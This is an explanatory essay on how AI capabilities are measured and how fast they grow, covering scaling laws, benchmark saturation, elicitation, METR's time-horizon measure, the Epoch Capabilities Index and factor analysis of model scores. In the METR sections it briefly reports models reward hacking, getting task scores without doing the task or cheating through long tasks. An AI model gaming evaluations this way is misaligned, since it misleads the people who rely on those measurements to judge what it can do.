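# How the cognitive capabilities of AI systems grow, and which trajectories are plausible

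## What counts as a cognitive capability and how it is measured

The cognitive capabilities of an artificial intelligence (AI) system are the kinds of mental work it can do, such as answering questions, translating, solving mathematical problems, writing software, or planning and carrying out a project. Until the late 2010s, engineers mostly built a separate system for each of these. A single model can now do many of them, some much better than others, and researchers disagree about how quickly models are gaining new abilities, how those abilities arise, and which will come next. The evidence in this debate depends on a few concepts that people outside the field, and often inside it, use loosely.

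### What it means to have a capability

A capability is what a system can do on a class of tasks when properly prompted and equipped. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose, roughly, that a model can do something if it would reliably succeed at it if it "tried". "Tried" is in quotation marks because the definition does not assume that a model has intentions.

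Their running example is a man called Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. If he judges one vase correctly, he may have been lucky. If he fails in a badly lit room, he may still have the skill. If he gets every vase right because he has already seen them all with their labels on, he has shown only that he remembers them. Language models raise the same problems. A model told to output 57 whatever it is asked will answer 23 + 34 correctly without adding anything.

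How reliable a capability needs to be depends on its use. Researchers often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task is correct. A model that solves a problem on 20% of independent attempts has a pass@10 of about 89% (1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89), but it would get all ten attempts right in only about one in ten million sets of ten. This model is useful to someone who can easily check its answers, but close to useless to someone who wants it to do the job unsupervised.

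None of this requires human-like understanding. If Kevin used some odd shortcut that gave the right verdict on every vase there is, Harding and Sharadin would grant him the ability. They want to know whether a success came from doing the task or from something that happened to coincide with it on that occasion, because a coincidence will not carry over to new cases.

### How a current model is made

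A large language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out random. Programmers specify a procedure that sets these numbers by learning from data. Nobody types in facts or grammar, as CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains.

Most of the learning happens in pretraining. The model receives text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each next token. After each batch of predictions, the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the actual next tokens more probable. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens.

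In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces whole answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. For GPT-4, the reward came from human feedback. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared the model before and after this stage on multiple-choice exam questions and found that it did equally well on average, so at that time the stage seems to have shaped how the model behaved more than what it knew. Developers have since added reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks, where a program checks the answer, such as mathematical problems with known solutions or code that must pass a set of tests. It is still unclear whether this creates abilities or mostly brings out existing ones.

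The last layer is ordinary software that van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, call the harness. It writes the model's prompts, calls tools such as a web browser, keeps track of state, and runs the loop of reasoning, acting and observing without a person steering each step. A harness complicates measurement because the test now measures the model and harness together. Harding and Sharadin suggest counting whatever stays fixed across all of a model's evaluations as part of the model, and treating elaborate scaffolding as creating a new model. The same model can get quite different scores in two harnesses, so a fair comparison has to state which harness the testers used.

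### Compute, loss and the scaling law

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A common estimate is six operations per parameter per token. For GPT-3 that gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3 × 10^23.

Loss is the average error of a model's predictions, and training lowers it. For text, it is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2.3 therefore means the model gave the right token a geometric mean probability of about 10%.

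A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss or performance to compute, model size or data. The usual form for compute is

L(C) = aC^(−b) + c

where C is training compute and a, b and c are constants. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, fitted it to models of images, video, captioned pictures and mathematical problems. They read c as the irreducible loss, the part that no model could remove because the data are not fully predictable. The term aC^(−b) is the reducible loss, the remaining gap between the model and the data, and b sets how fast it shrinks.

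This worked example uses a = 1710, b = 1/6 and c = 1.76, the constants that *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) gives for Chinchilla, a family of language models of many sizes.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss | Total loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 1.17 | 2.93 | 5.4% |
| 10^20 | 0.79 | 2.55 | 7.8% |
| 10^21 | 0.54 | 2.30 | 10.0% |

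Ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−1/6), or about 0.68. The reducible loss falls smoothly as compute grows, but each halving requires 64 times as much compute.

The curve fits almost perfectly, but Liu and Gore took the exponent from their own theory and fitted the curve to seven points, all below about 6 × 10^21 FLOP. GPT-3 was trained with about fifty times that much compute. The constant c is also hard to estimate for language. In 2020, Henighan and colleagues could not estimate it even from their largest models, and their law for text omits it.

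Loss also doesn't show directly what a model can do. We can't tell from a loss of 2.30 whether a model can do long division, and abilities may still be improving when the loss curve flattens. When Henighan and colleagues trained their image models further to classify pictures, the larger ones kept getting better at it even where the loss on generating images had almost levelled off. The last small reductions in loss apparently reflected a good deal of learning about image content.

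### From one task to many

Jason Wei and Rishi Bommasani recount in Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2022) that for about two decades, researchers mostly trained each neural network for one task, such as spotting cats in pictures or translating English into Swahili, on examples that people had labelled for that task. By 2018, researchers could pretrain one general language model and then adapt it to each task by fine-tuning, but this still typically took thousands of labelled examples or more per task.

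Work on GPT-2 in 2019 suggested a way around this. A user could phrase the task as text for the model to continue ("The Swahili translation of 'artificial intelligence' is ...") without changing its parameters. This worked badly, and GPT-2 got only 4% on Natural Questions, a test of factual questions. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) tested GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger, on more than two dozen datasets with the task given only in the prompt. GPT-3 scored 14.6% on Natural Questions without examples and 29.9% with several. On TriviaQA, another test of factual questions, it scored 71.2% and beat systems fine-tuned for the task.

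Reasoning models followed, building on the earlier finding that large models solve more word problems when prompted to write out intermediate steps, a technique known as chain-of-thought prompting. From 2024, developers trained this behavior into models, largely with reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks, so that the models work through a problem at length before answering.

With a harness around them, such models became agents, which act, look at the result and try again, in some cases for hours. A percentage of correct answers describes this kind of work poorly, which led to a newer measure, the time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a skilled human needs for the task. A model with a two-hour horizon at 50% finishes about half of the tasks that take a skilled human two hours. The horizon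 does not measure how long the model itself runs.

### Benchmarks and saturation

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare systems. MMLU, a well-known one, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. In OpenAI's 2023 report GPT-3.5 scored 70.0% on it and GPT-4 86.4%. Several models have since passed 90%, and *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) lists GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 among the recent models whose developers report no MMLU score at all. (It would be a mistake to take the missing score for a bad one.)

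A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so near its ceiling that it no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, distinguish saturation from stagnation, where the top models' scores cluster well below what later models may reach. They examined 60 text benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29.

The "nearly half" figure is less reliable than the ranking of benchmarks from most to least saturated. The index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the noise expected in that gap. To keep huge tests from dominating, it calculates the noise from the square root of the number of questions. Suppose the two models score 92% and 90% on a test with 10,000 questions. The index treats the test as if it had 100 questions, which puts the noise at about 4 points and the index at 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1,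 a level the paper calls "high". With all 10,000 questions, the noise would be 0.4 points and the index practically zero. In the paper's own check using full question counts, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although the ranking hardly changed. The index also measures only how close the leading models' scores are, so a test that they all fail equally can count as saturated.

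A saturated benchmark may mean that models have mastered the task, if the test was a good one, or that the test was too small or too narrow to detect remaining differences. Harding and Sharadin point out that no benchmark tests exactly what people want from a system in use, and that some capabilities, such as making a new scientific discovery or writing beautiful poetry, may never have a good benchmark.

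One response is to pool many tests. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for each model, estimated from many benchmarks. Others look for a general factor, a single statistical dimension that explains much of the variation in scores across tests, as psychologists have long done with people.

### Why a failed test does not prove absence

Elicitation is the use of prompts, tools and extra training to bring out what a model can do, and it can change a score substantially. Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on WebQuestions, another set of factual questions, in three ways. The model scored 14.4% with only an instruction, 25.3% with one worked example added, and 41.5% with several. Its parameters were the same each time, so a tester who used only the instruction would have measured about a third of what the model could do.

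No single prompt is best for all models. On LAMBADA, where the task is to supply the last word of a passage, a fill-in-the-blank format with several examples raised GPT-3's score by about ten points but lowered the smallest model's by almost twenty. Similarly, Wei and Bommasani report that chain-of-thought prompting worsened results on school mathematics for models trained with less than roughly 10^22 FLOP and greatly improved them for models trained with more. Giving every model the same prompt can therefore understate what some of them can do, even though it looks fair.

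A model may fail a test even though it has the capability being tested. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which a model acquires only through training. A single failed test cannot show whether a capability is latent or absent. CSET concludes that evaluations can generally show that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one, and adds that long after a model was trained, people have found simple techniques that greatly improved its results.

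Taken too far, this reasoning would make it impossible to test any claim that a model lacks a capability, since one can always blame the prompt. In practice, if many testers try varied prompts, good tools and some fine-tuning, and the model still fails, a missing capability becomes the better explanation. However, elicitation must not supply the answer, as the "output 57" prompt does. Even the role of ordinary worked examples is unclear, and Brown and colleagues leave open whether GPT-3 learns a task from them or recognises one it met in pretraining.

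A model can pass a test without having the capability the test is meant to measure, because the questions may have been in its training data. For GPT-4's exams, OpenAI also ran a version without the questions it found in the training data and reported the lower of the two scores.

### Two meanings of "emergent"

The word "emergent" causes confusion because it has two meanings. The older one comes from the study of complex systems, such as ant colonies, and describes behaviour of the whole that is hard to predict from the parts. CSET observes that every ability of a neural network is emergent in this sense. Developers design the learning procedure and find out afterwards what the model can do.

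The newer meaning concerns model size. In 2022, Wei, Bommasani and their co-authors defined an emergent ability as one that is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. They meant abilities that also appear abruptly and that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from smaller models, although the definition, taken literally, would also cover abilities that grow gradually. Researchers dispute whether such jumps are real or result from all-or-nothing scoring.

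The first meaning does not imply the second. If a model can translate Swahili without being programmed to, that follows from how training works and is no evidence that the skill appeared suddenly. Popular accounts often confuse the two meanings. CSET cites a television report that described AI systems as "teaching themselves skills".

Once these meanings are distinguished, three questions remain: how fast abilities grow, whether they appear abruptly, and whether anyone can predict which will appear next. Answering one does not settle the others. An ability can improve steadily for years and still surprise everyone because nobody had thought to test for it. Another can improve sharply between two generations of models in the year a forecaster predicted. Researchers can also use a scaling law to predict the loss of a model that does not yet exist without being able to tell from it what the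 model will be able to do.

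## What benchmark records show about the pace of progress

Plotting the best score on a benchmark against time can show how fast AI systems are improving only until the benchmark saturates. After that, the curve flattens even if the leading models are improving as fast as ever. Researchers then switch to a harder test, on which the same models start near zero, and it isn't obvious how 20% on the new test compares with 95% on the old one.

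There are two main ways around this. One is to combine many benchmarks into a single scale, as Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* does. The other is to measure models' time horizons, which METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, publishes on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Both records show models improving year after year. METR's also suggests that the pace has picked up since 2024, but the size of the speed-up depends heavily on the choice of tasks, and by spring 2026 the strongest models had reached the limit of what those tasks could measure.

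### Joining many tests into one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rests on a formula that predicts what any model should score on any benchmark:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. With α = 1, a model two points above the difficulty should score 88%, and a model four points above it 98%. The formula therefore allows for saturation, because a large gain in C adds very little to a score near the ceiling.

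Nobody knows C, D or α in advance. The starting point is a table of scores with many gaps, since no model takes every test. A computer adjusts all the unknowns together until the predicted scores come as near as possible to the actual ones. What holds the scale together is that some models have taken both old and new tests. Here is an invented case, with α = 1 throughout:

| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
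|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | not tested |
| Middle model | 88% | 12% |
| New model | not tested | 50% |

If the easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0, the old model's score of 50% on it gives that model a capability of 0. The middle model scores 88%, which puts its capability at 2. It scores 12% on the hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is two points higher, at 4. The new model scores 50% on the hard benchmark, so its capability is also 4. The old and new models have no benchmark in common, but this method places them four points apart on one scale. The formula also predicts that the old model would score about 2% on the hard benchmark and the new model about 98% on the easy one.

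With this method, an error in one score can distort the estimates for other models and benchmarks. If some of the easy benchmark's questions had leaked into the middle model's training data, and the model would have scored 73% without the leak, correcting the score would lower its estimated capability from 2 to 1. The hard benchmark's estimated difficulty would then fall from 4 to 3, and so would the new model's estimated capability, without anyone retesting the new model. Having many overlapping benchmarks reduces the effect of a single bad score, but it wouldn't correct an error that affects most of the tests at once.

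The zero and unit of such a scale are arbitrary. Adding 100 to every C and every D changes no prediction, and neither does multiplying them all by ten and dividing α by ten. An ECI value therefore means little on its own, and people interpret differences between values by relating them to another measure. According to the technology writer Ramez Naam, among the models METR has tested, a difference of about five ECI points corresponded to a doubling of the length of task a model completes 80% of the time. Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that ECI scores have risen steadily for years.

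Small differences between the top models are harder to interpret, because which model leads can depend on the collection of tests used. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has the same ECI as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, as the blogger Zvi reports in *AI #195*, but trails it by three points on a rival index from the firm Artificial Analysis.

### Measuring tasks by human time

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a program can check the result. To find out how hard a task is, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt it as quickly as they can. They have about five years' experience on average, and generally get the same instructions and tools as the models. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Where there are no reliable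 human times, METR uses experts' estimates or the times from its own quality checks.

Then the models take the tasks. METR picks a suitable harness on a small separate set of tasks and runs the model six times on each task in the main set. Reviewers check for reward hacks, runs in which the model got the score without doing what the task asked. A logistic curve then relates the chance of success to task length:

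p(t) = σ(b(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the time a task takes a human, b is the slope, and h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the chance of success is 80%. Since σ(x) = 0.8 when x is about 1.39, it lies about 1.39/b doublings below the 50% horizon.

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes on METR's first set of tasks, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The two horizons are 3.4 doublings apart, which makes b about 0.41. On that curve, the model would have a 71% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 33% chance of completing a 16-hour one. Its 99% horizon would be about seven seconds. METR does not report 99% horizons because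 measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could ruin the result.

METR's formula has the same shape as Epoch's, with the logarithm of human time in place of the difficulty D and the logarithm of the horizon in place of the capability C. Epoch estimates difficulty from the models' own scores, while METR fixes it beforehand by timing people, so METR's scale is in units of time, which have a meaning outside the test.

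A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time across tasks of that length, but its chances vary widely from task to task. On tasks of roughly two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project. Someone who already knows the code would often be faster, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. The two-hour figure also applies only to this kind of work. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with quite different horizon lengths, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

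People often overlook these qualifications. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how screenshots of the chart circulate widely, often with the suggestion that AI will soon replace many knowledge workers. METR says that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs.

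### How fast the horizon has grown

The first ChatGPT model, GPT-3.5, could do programming tasks that took a person about 30 seconds. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's task lengths for later models in round numbers. The last column of this table is calculated from the others.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Months per doubling since the model above |
|---|---|---|---|
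| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3.0 |

The estimates in the table show an acceleration, but the last one is very uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. A true horizon of 5 hours would mean a doubling time of about eight months since GPT-5, the slowest in the table, while 66 hours would mean a doubling time of six weeks. Lee quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." He concludes that nobody can tell from these figures whether the latest acceleration is real.

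A trend fitted to many models is steadier than a comparison of two. In January 2026 METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, a revised set of tasks, and recalculated its doubling times:

| Models included | Doubling time, first version | Doubling time, version 1.1 | Growth per year at the 1.1 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| from 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| from 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
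| from 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

In both versions, growth is faster in the later periods, which is the best evidence in METR's record that progress has sped up. How much it has sped up is less certain, because METR gives no confidence interval for the figures from 2024 and did not retest the oldest models. The 2019 row for version 1.1 therefore uses the earlier values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

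The gap between the two versions is informative too, because mostly the same models went into both. METR had added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, some because the instructions were confusing, the scoring was wrong or a model could easily cheat. As a result, one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, while Opus 4.5 rose from 289 to 320 minutes. With the old tasks, then, Opus 4.5 had 34 times the horizon of that GPT-4, and with the new ones 89 times, although neither model had changed. METR thinks the new set is better overall, and that its tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. The new 131-day doubling time falls inside the old estimate's confidence interval, if only just. (In March 2026 METR also corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, so the January values are no longer its current ones.)

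*METR Time Horizons*, an essay written in response to the January release, estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. An 89-day doubling time implies 17-fold growth, so the data leave the recent rate quite uncertain. The essay predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizable share of developers' compute spending. Its reasoning is that a developer can easily increase a small reinforcement learning budget tenfold, but once that budget makes up much of total spending, it can grow only about as fast as the total.

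*WeirdML Time Horizons* offers a partial check, using different tasks and models from June 2023 to February 2026. A single curve fits its data very well. However, a language model estimated how long each task would take a median AI researcher without AI help. METR timed real people and let them use language models on some of its machine-learning tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter. The two series can therefore support each other on whether growth has been steady, but hardly on how long a task a given model can do.

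### Why the longest horizons are so uncertain

Version 1.1 contains 228 tasks, of which only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had people complete just five of those 31, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. Even so, the upper end of the confidence interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate with the first set of tasks to 2.3 times with version 1.1.

The shortage of long tasks matters more because the success curve has a shallow slope. At the slope implied by the first results for Opus 4.5, a rise in success from 50% to 60% at a given length doubles the horizon. On 31 long tasks, that rise is about three more successes, though this is only a rough guide because the fit also uses the shorter tasks. If a model cheats its way through several long tasks, reviewers' decision to count those runs as successes rather than failures can therefore change its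 horizon by a large factor, while its score on the whole set barely changes.

The harness has a smaller effect. When METR moved the same set of older tasks from its old harness to a new one, the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164 minutes and that of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 to 78. All the changes were within the confidence intervals, but GPT-4o and o3 did measurably better in the old harness.

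The human times add a further source of error. METR averages only the successful attempts and treats the result as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reran the analysis with the uncertainty included:

- The confidence intervals for the horizons widened by 14%.
- Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28–47%, since a task that defeated some professionals is harder than the successful times suggest.
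- A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. If all the human times were half what they should be, every horizon would also be half what it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. An error affects the doubling time only if it changes with task length. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have had stronger people on the harder tasks, and the available data cannot rule this out. They would have finished sooner, so the long tasks would look shorter than they are and growth would look slower than it is.

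So errors in timing change the doubling time only a little. Changing the tasks had a larger effect, reducing it from 165 to 131 days.

On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The test had reached a ceiling, as other benchmarks do, even though it was designed to avoid one and METR had doubled its supply of long tasks little more than three months earlier.

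Others have since tried to estimate the horizons of newer models indirectly. Naam describes a chart by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which uses Anthropic's internal capability index to estimate that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. This assumes that the relation between index points and horizons continues beyond the range that METR's tasks can check. It may, but because the estimate projects the old trend, it isn't evidence that the trend has continued.

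### Tasks that need judgment

METR's own response to the shortage of hard tasks came on 20 November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published evaluations of public models on skills relevant to speeding up AI research. The update added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, and some more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially. (The article gives four months as the doubling time in METR's original chart. METR's own figure for that chart was about seven.)

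Models did worse on work that called for judgment. In one exercise, they designed new AI evaluations, which METR researchers graded. In another, they scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

Newsroom America reports two results on evaluation design that are hard to reconcile. It says that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, when models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". The article does not define the bar, but both statements can be true if the bar marks acceptable work and researchers would only want to use an evaluation that is better than that. If the second statement is right, models have improved a good deal in a year at something they still do poorly. In that case, the staff's judgment would be a misleading summary of the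 trend, though a fair one of what METR got out of the exercise.

One reason to expect such a gap is that reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply to work like choosing a research direction, where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to show. METR's tasks are mostly checkable, so a trend on them could overstate how fast models are improving at other work. METR had already found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when their work is graded as a whole and not only on whether it passes automatic checks.

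We can't tell from any of this whether models' judgment is improving more slowly than their other abilities or at the same pace from a lower start. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative evaluations but was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, and he said that a fuller understanding would take much more work. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. People have to grade such work, which is slow, and a verdict such as "borderline above the bar" compares a model with one standard but doesn't measure how much it has improved.

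### Whether capability has a measurable speed

That last difficulty may apply to every benchmark. To say that progress has doubled in speed, one needs an interval scale, on which equal steps stand for equal amounts of progress. Degrees Celsius form an interval scale for temperature, but the Mohs scale only ranks minerals by hardness. It places topaz at 8, corundum at 9 and diamond at 10, although the step from corundum to diamond is several times larger than the step from topaz to corundum. If benchmark scores resemble the Mohs scale, they can show that one model is better than another but not how much better, and questions about acceleration or the returns to more compute have no definite answer.

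The size of a gain in a benchmark score is a poor guide to its importance. On a test of making scientific breakthroughs, a rise from 0% to 1% would be momentous, while a rise from 50% to 60% would mostly add convenience. On a test of driving a car safely, the last percentage point matters most. Converting scores to an index doesn't remove the problem. The ECI formula gives equal steps only because it assumes a logistic curve. Stretching the upper half of the scale and altering the curve to compensate would fit every score just as well, but progress that looked steady on the first scale would then appear to accelerate.

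The time horizon is a better scale, since an hour of skilled work is the same unit at any point on it. But it measures the length of tasks, not how much a model has to improve to handle longer ones. Going from one minute to two may require a different amount of improvement than going from eight hours to sixteen. The horizons in Lee's table rise by 36 minutes, then 140, then 540, which is a dramatic acceleration. In doublings, they rise by 3.3, 2.2 and 2.0, over shorter and shorter periods. Both descriptions are correct, and which is more useful depends on what someone wants to predict.

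A reasonable reply is that a scale is useful if it helps people make predictions. The logarithm of the horizon has risen in a nearly straight line for years, and ECI points track it well enough for Naam's rule of five points per doubling. If that regularity continues, it can help to forecast when models will manage tasks of a given length, whatever capability "really" is. This answers much of the objection for forecasts of benchmark results, but less of it for predictions about the world outside, because both measures draw heavily on tests with clear right answers and could agree with each other while missing the same things. For example, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 agents completed an estimated 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. That is fast growth, but it started from a much lower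 level than METR's chart would suggest.

After four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, METR concluded on 5 November 2026 that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly thanks to help from AI models, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The underlying figure, according to Naam, is that Anthropic's internal capability index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. That ratio compares points per year, so it means twice the progress only if a point near the top of the index is worth about the same as a point lower down.

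Even if progress is accelerating, the cause is disputed. Naam argues that much of Anthropic's acceleration in the public record came from catching up with competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. Outsiders cannot settle the matter because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in METR's report, saying it was proprietary and could help competitors. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the report's conclusions and said of the speed-up that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

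## What batteries of tests show about breadth and unevenness

The ECI and the time horizon both reduce a model to a single number. This works only if models that are better at one kind of mental work are usually better at the others too. Psychologists have asked the same question about people since 1904, when Charles Spearman observed that scores on very different mental tests tend to rise together. Researchers have applied psychologists' methods to language models, whose benchmark scores move together even more closely than people's test scores do. The reason is less clear, and a model with a high overall score may still lack abilities that nearly every adult has.

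### How factor analysis works

Factor analysis looks for a few hidden dimensions that could account for the correlations among many tests. Suppose a large number of models have taken three tests, with these invented correlations:

| | Mathematics | Coding | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Coding | 0.72 | 1 | 0.56 |
| Reading | 0.63 | 0.56 | 1 |

A test's loading is its correlation with the factor that the tests share. If they share only one factor, the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.9 for mathematics, 0.8 for coding and 0.7 for reading fit the table exactly (for example, 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72). The square of a loading is the share of the test's variance that the factor explains, which is 81% for mathematics, 64% for coding and 49% for reading, or 65% on average.

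A single factor's perfect fit on three tests is weak evidence, because three loadings can match almost any three positive correlations. Ten tests have 45 correlations but only ten loadings, so a single factor can easily fail to fit them. Researchers often decide how many factors to keep by using parallel analysis, which repeats the calculation on random data and keeps only the factors stronger than the random ones.

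"Explains" has only its statistical meaning here. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) distinguishes psychometric g, the pattern of correlations, from psychological g, a real mental capacity that would cause the pattern. Hardly anyone disputes the pattern in people, but psychologists have argued for a century about whether a single capacity causes it.

### One dominant factor, so far

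Early results differed on the number of factors. Burnell and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Ilić and Gignac (2024) analysed 591 models on 12 benchmarks and found a general factor that explained about 66% of the variance. The two results are compatible if Burnell's three abilities tend to be correlated across models. Ilić and Gignac preferred to call their factor achievement rather than intelligence, because it looked more like acquired knowledge than skill with unfamiliar problems.

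The largest recent analysis, in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026), used scores for 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. Parallel analysis supported a single factor, on which every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. The factor explained 75% of the variance in scores, compared with typically 40–60% in people.

Collections of models range from small, old ones to the best available, and a wide range of ability raises every correlation between tests. A study of people that included both toddlers and professors would also find an almost perfect correlation between vocabulary and arithmetic. High correlations among models therefore don't show that models have more unified minds than people.

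Krakauer asked whether the general factor has changed over time. He applied principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis, to scores on four benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (coding).

| Period | Models | Variance explained by the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
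| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer thinks the factor was strongest while every developer was scaling up much the same recipe, and that it began to split when reasoning models arrived. The last row can't support this, because random scores for four models on four tests would give a first component that explains about 60% of the variance on average, and three models would give over 70%. Krakauer also says that four models are too few to confirm a second factor. The middle rows are more reliable, since chance would produce only about half the variance there, but a fall from 92% to 80% between groups of eight and seven models is still weak evidence.

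Benchmark saturation could also explain the fall. By late 2024 three of the four benchmarks were close to saturated, so the differences between the leading models were largely noise, which doesn't correlate across benchmarks. When Krakauer added models one at a time and kept the old ones in, the first component explained more than 90% of the variance throughout and 93% at the end.

His search for specialised abilities beneath the general factor has a similar problem. He added a fifth benchmark, the graduate-level science test GPQA Diamond, subtracted the general component from the scores of 19 models, and correlated what was left. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. The subtraction alone would produce nearly that figure, though he takes it as a sign of specialisation. The five benchmarks weigh about equally in the general component, so each model's five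 remainders add up to roughly zero, and five equally variable quantities that always sum to zero have an average correlation of −0.25. The positive correlations between MATH and GPQA (+0.59) and between GSM8K and HumanEval (+0.53) are more interesting, because they hint at a difference between hard reasoning and routine step-by-step work.

### Model size as the common cause

A general factor could arise without any common mental ability. Suppose mathematics and reading depend on entirely separate mechanisms in a model, but each improves with model size, correlating with it at 0.9. The two scores will then correlate at 0.81. Someone with only the scores cannot distinguish this from a shared ability, because size plays the same role in the equations as the factor would.

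Training data could have the same effect. Developers train on overlapping internet text and know which benchmarks they will be judged on, so a developer with better data may improve on all of them at once. Tests may also require some of the same skills. Godfrey Thomson argued against Spearman in 1916 that if each test draws on a random half of a large pool of small, independent skills, any two tests will correlate at about 0.5 even if there is no general ability.

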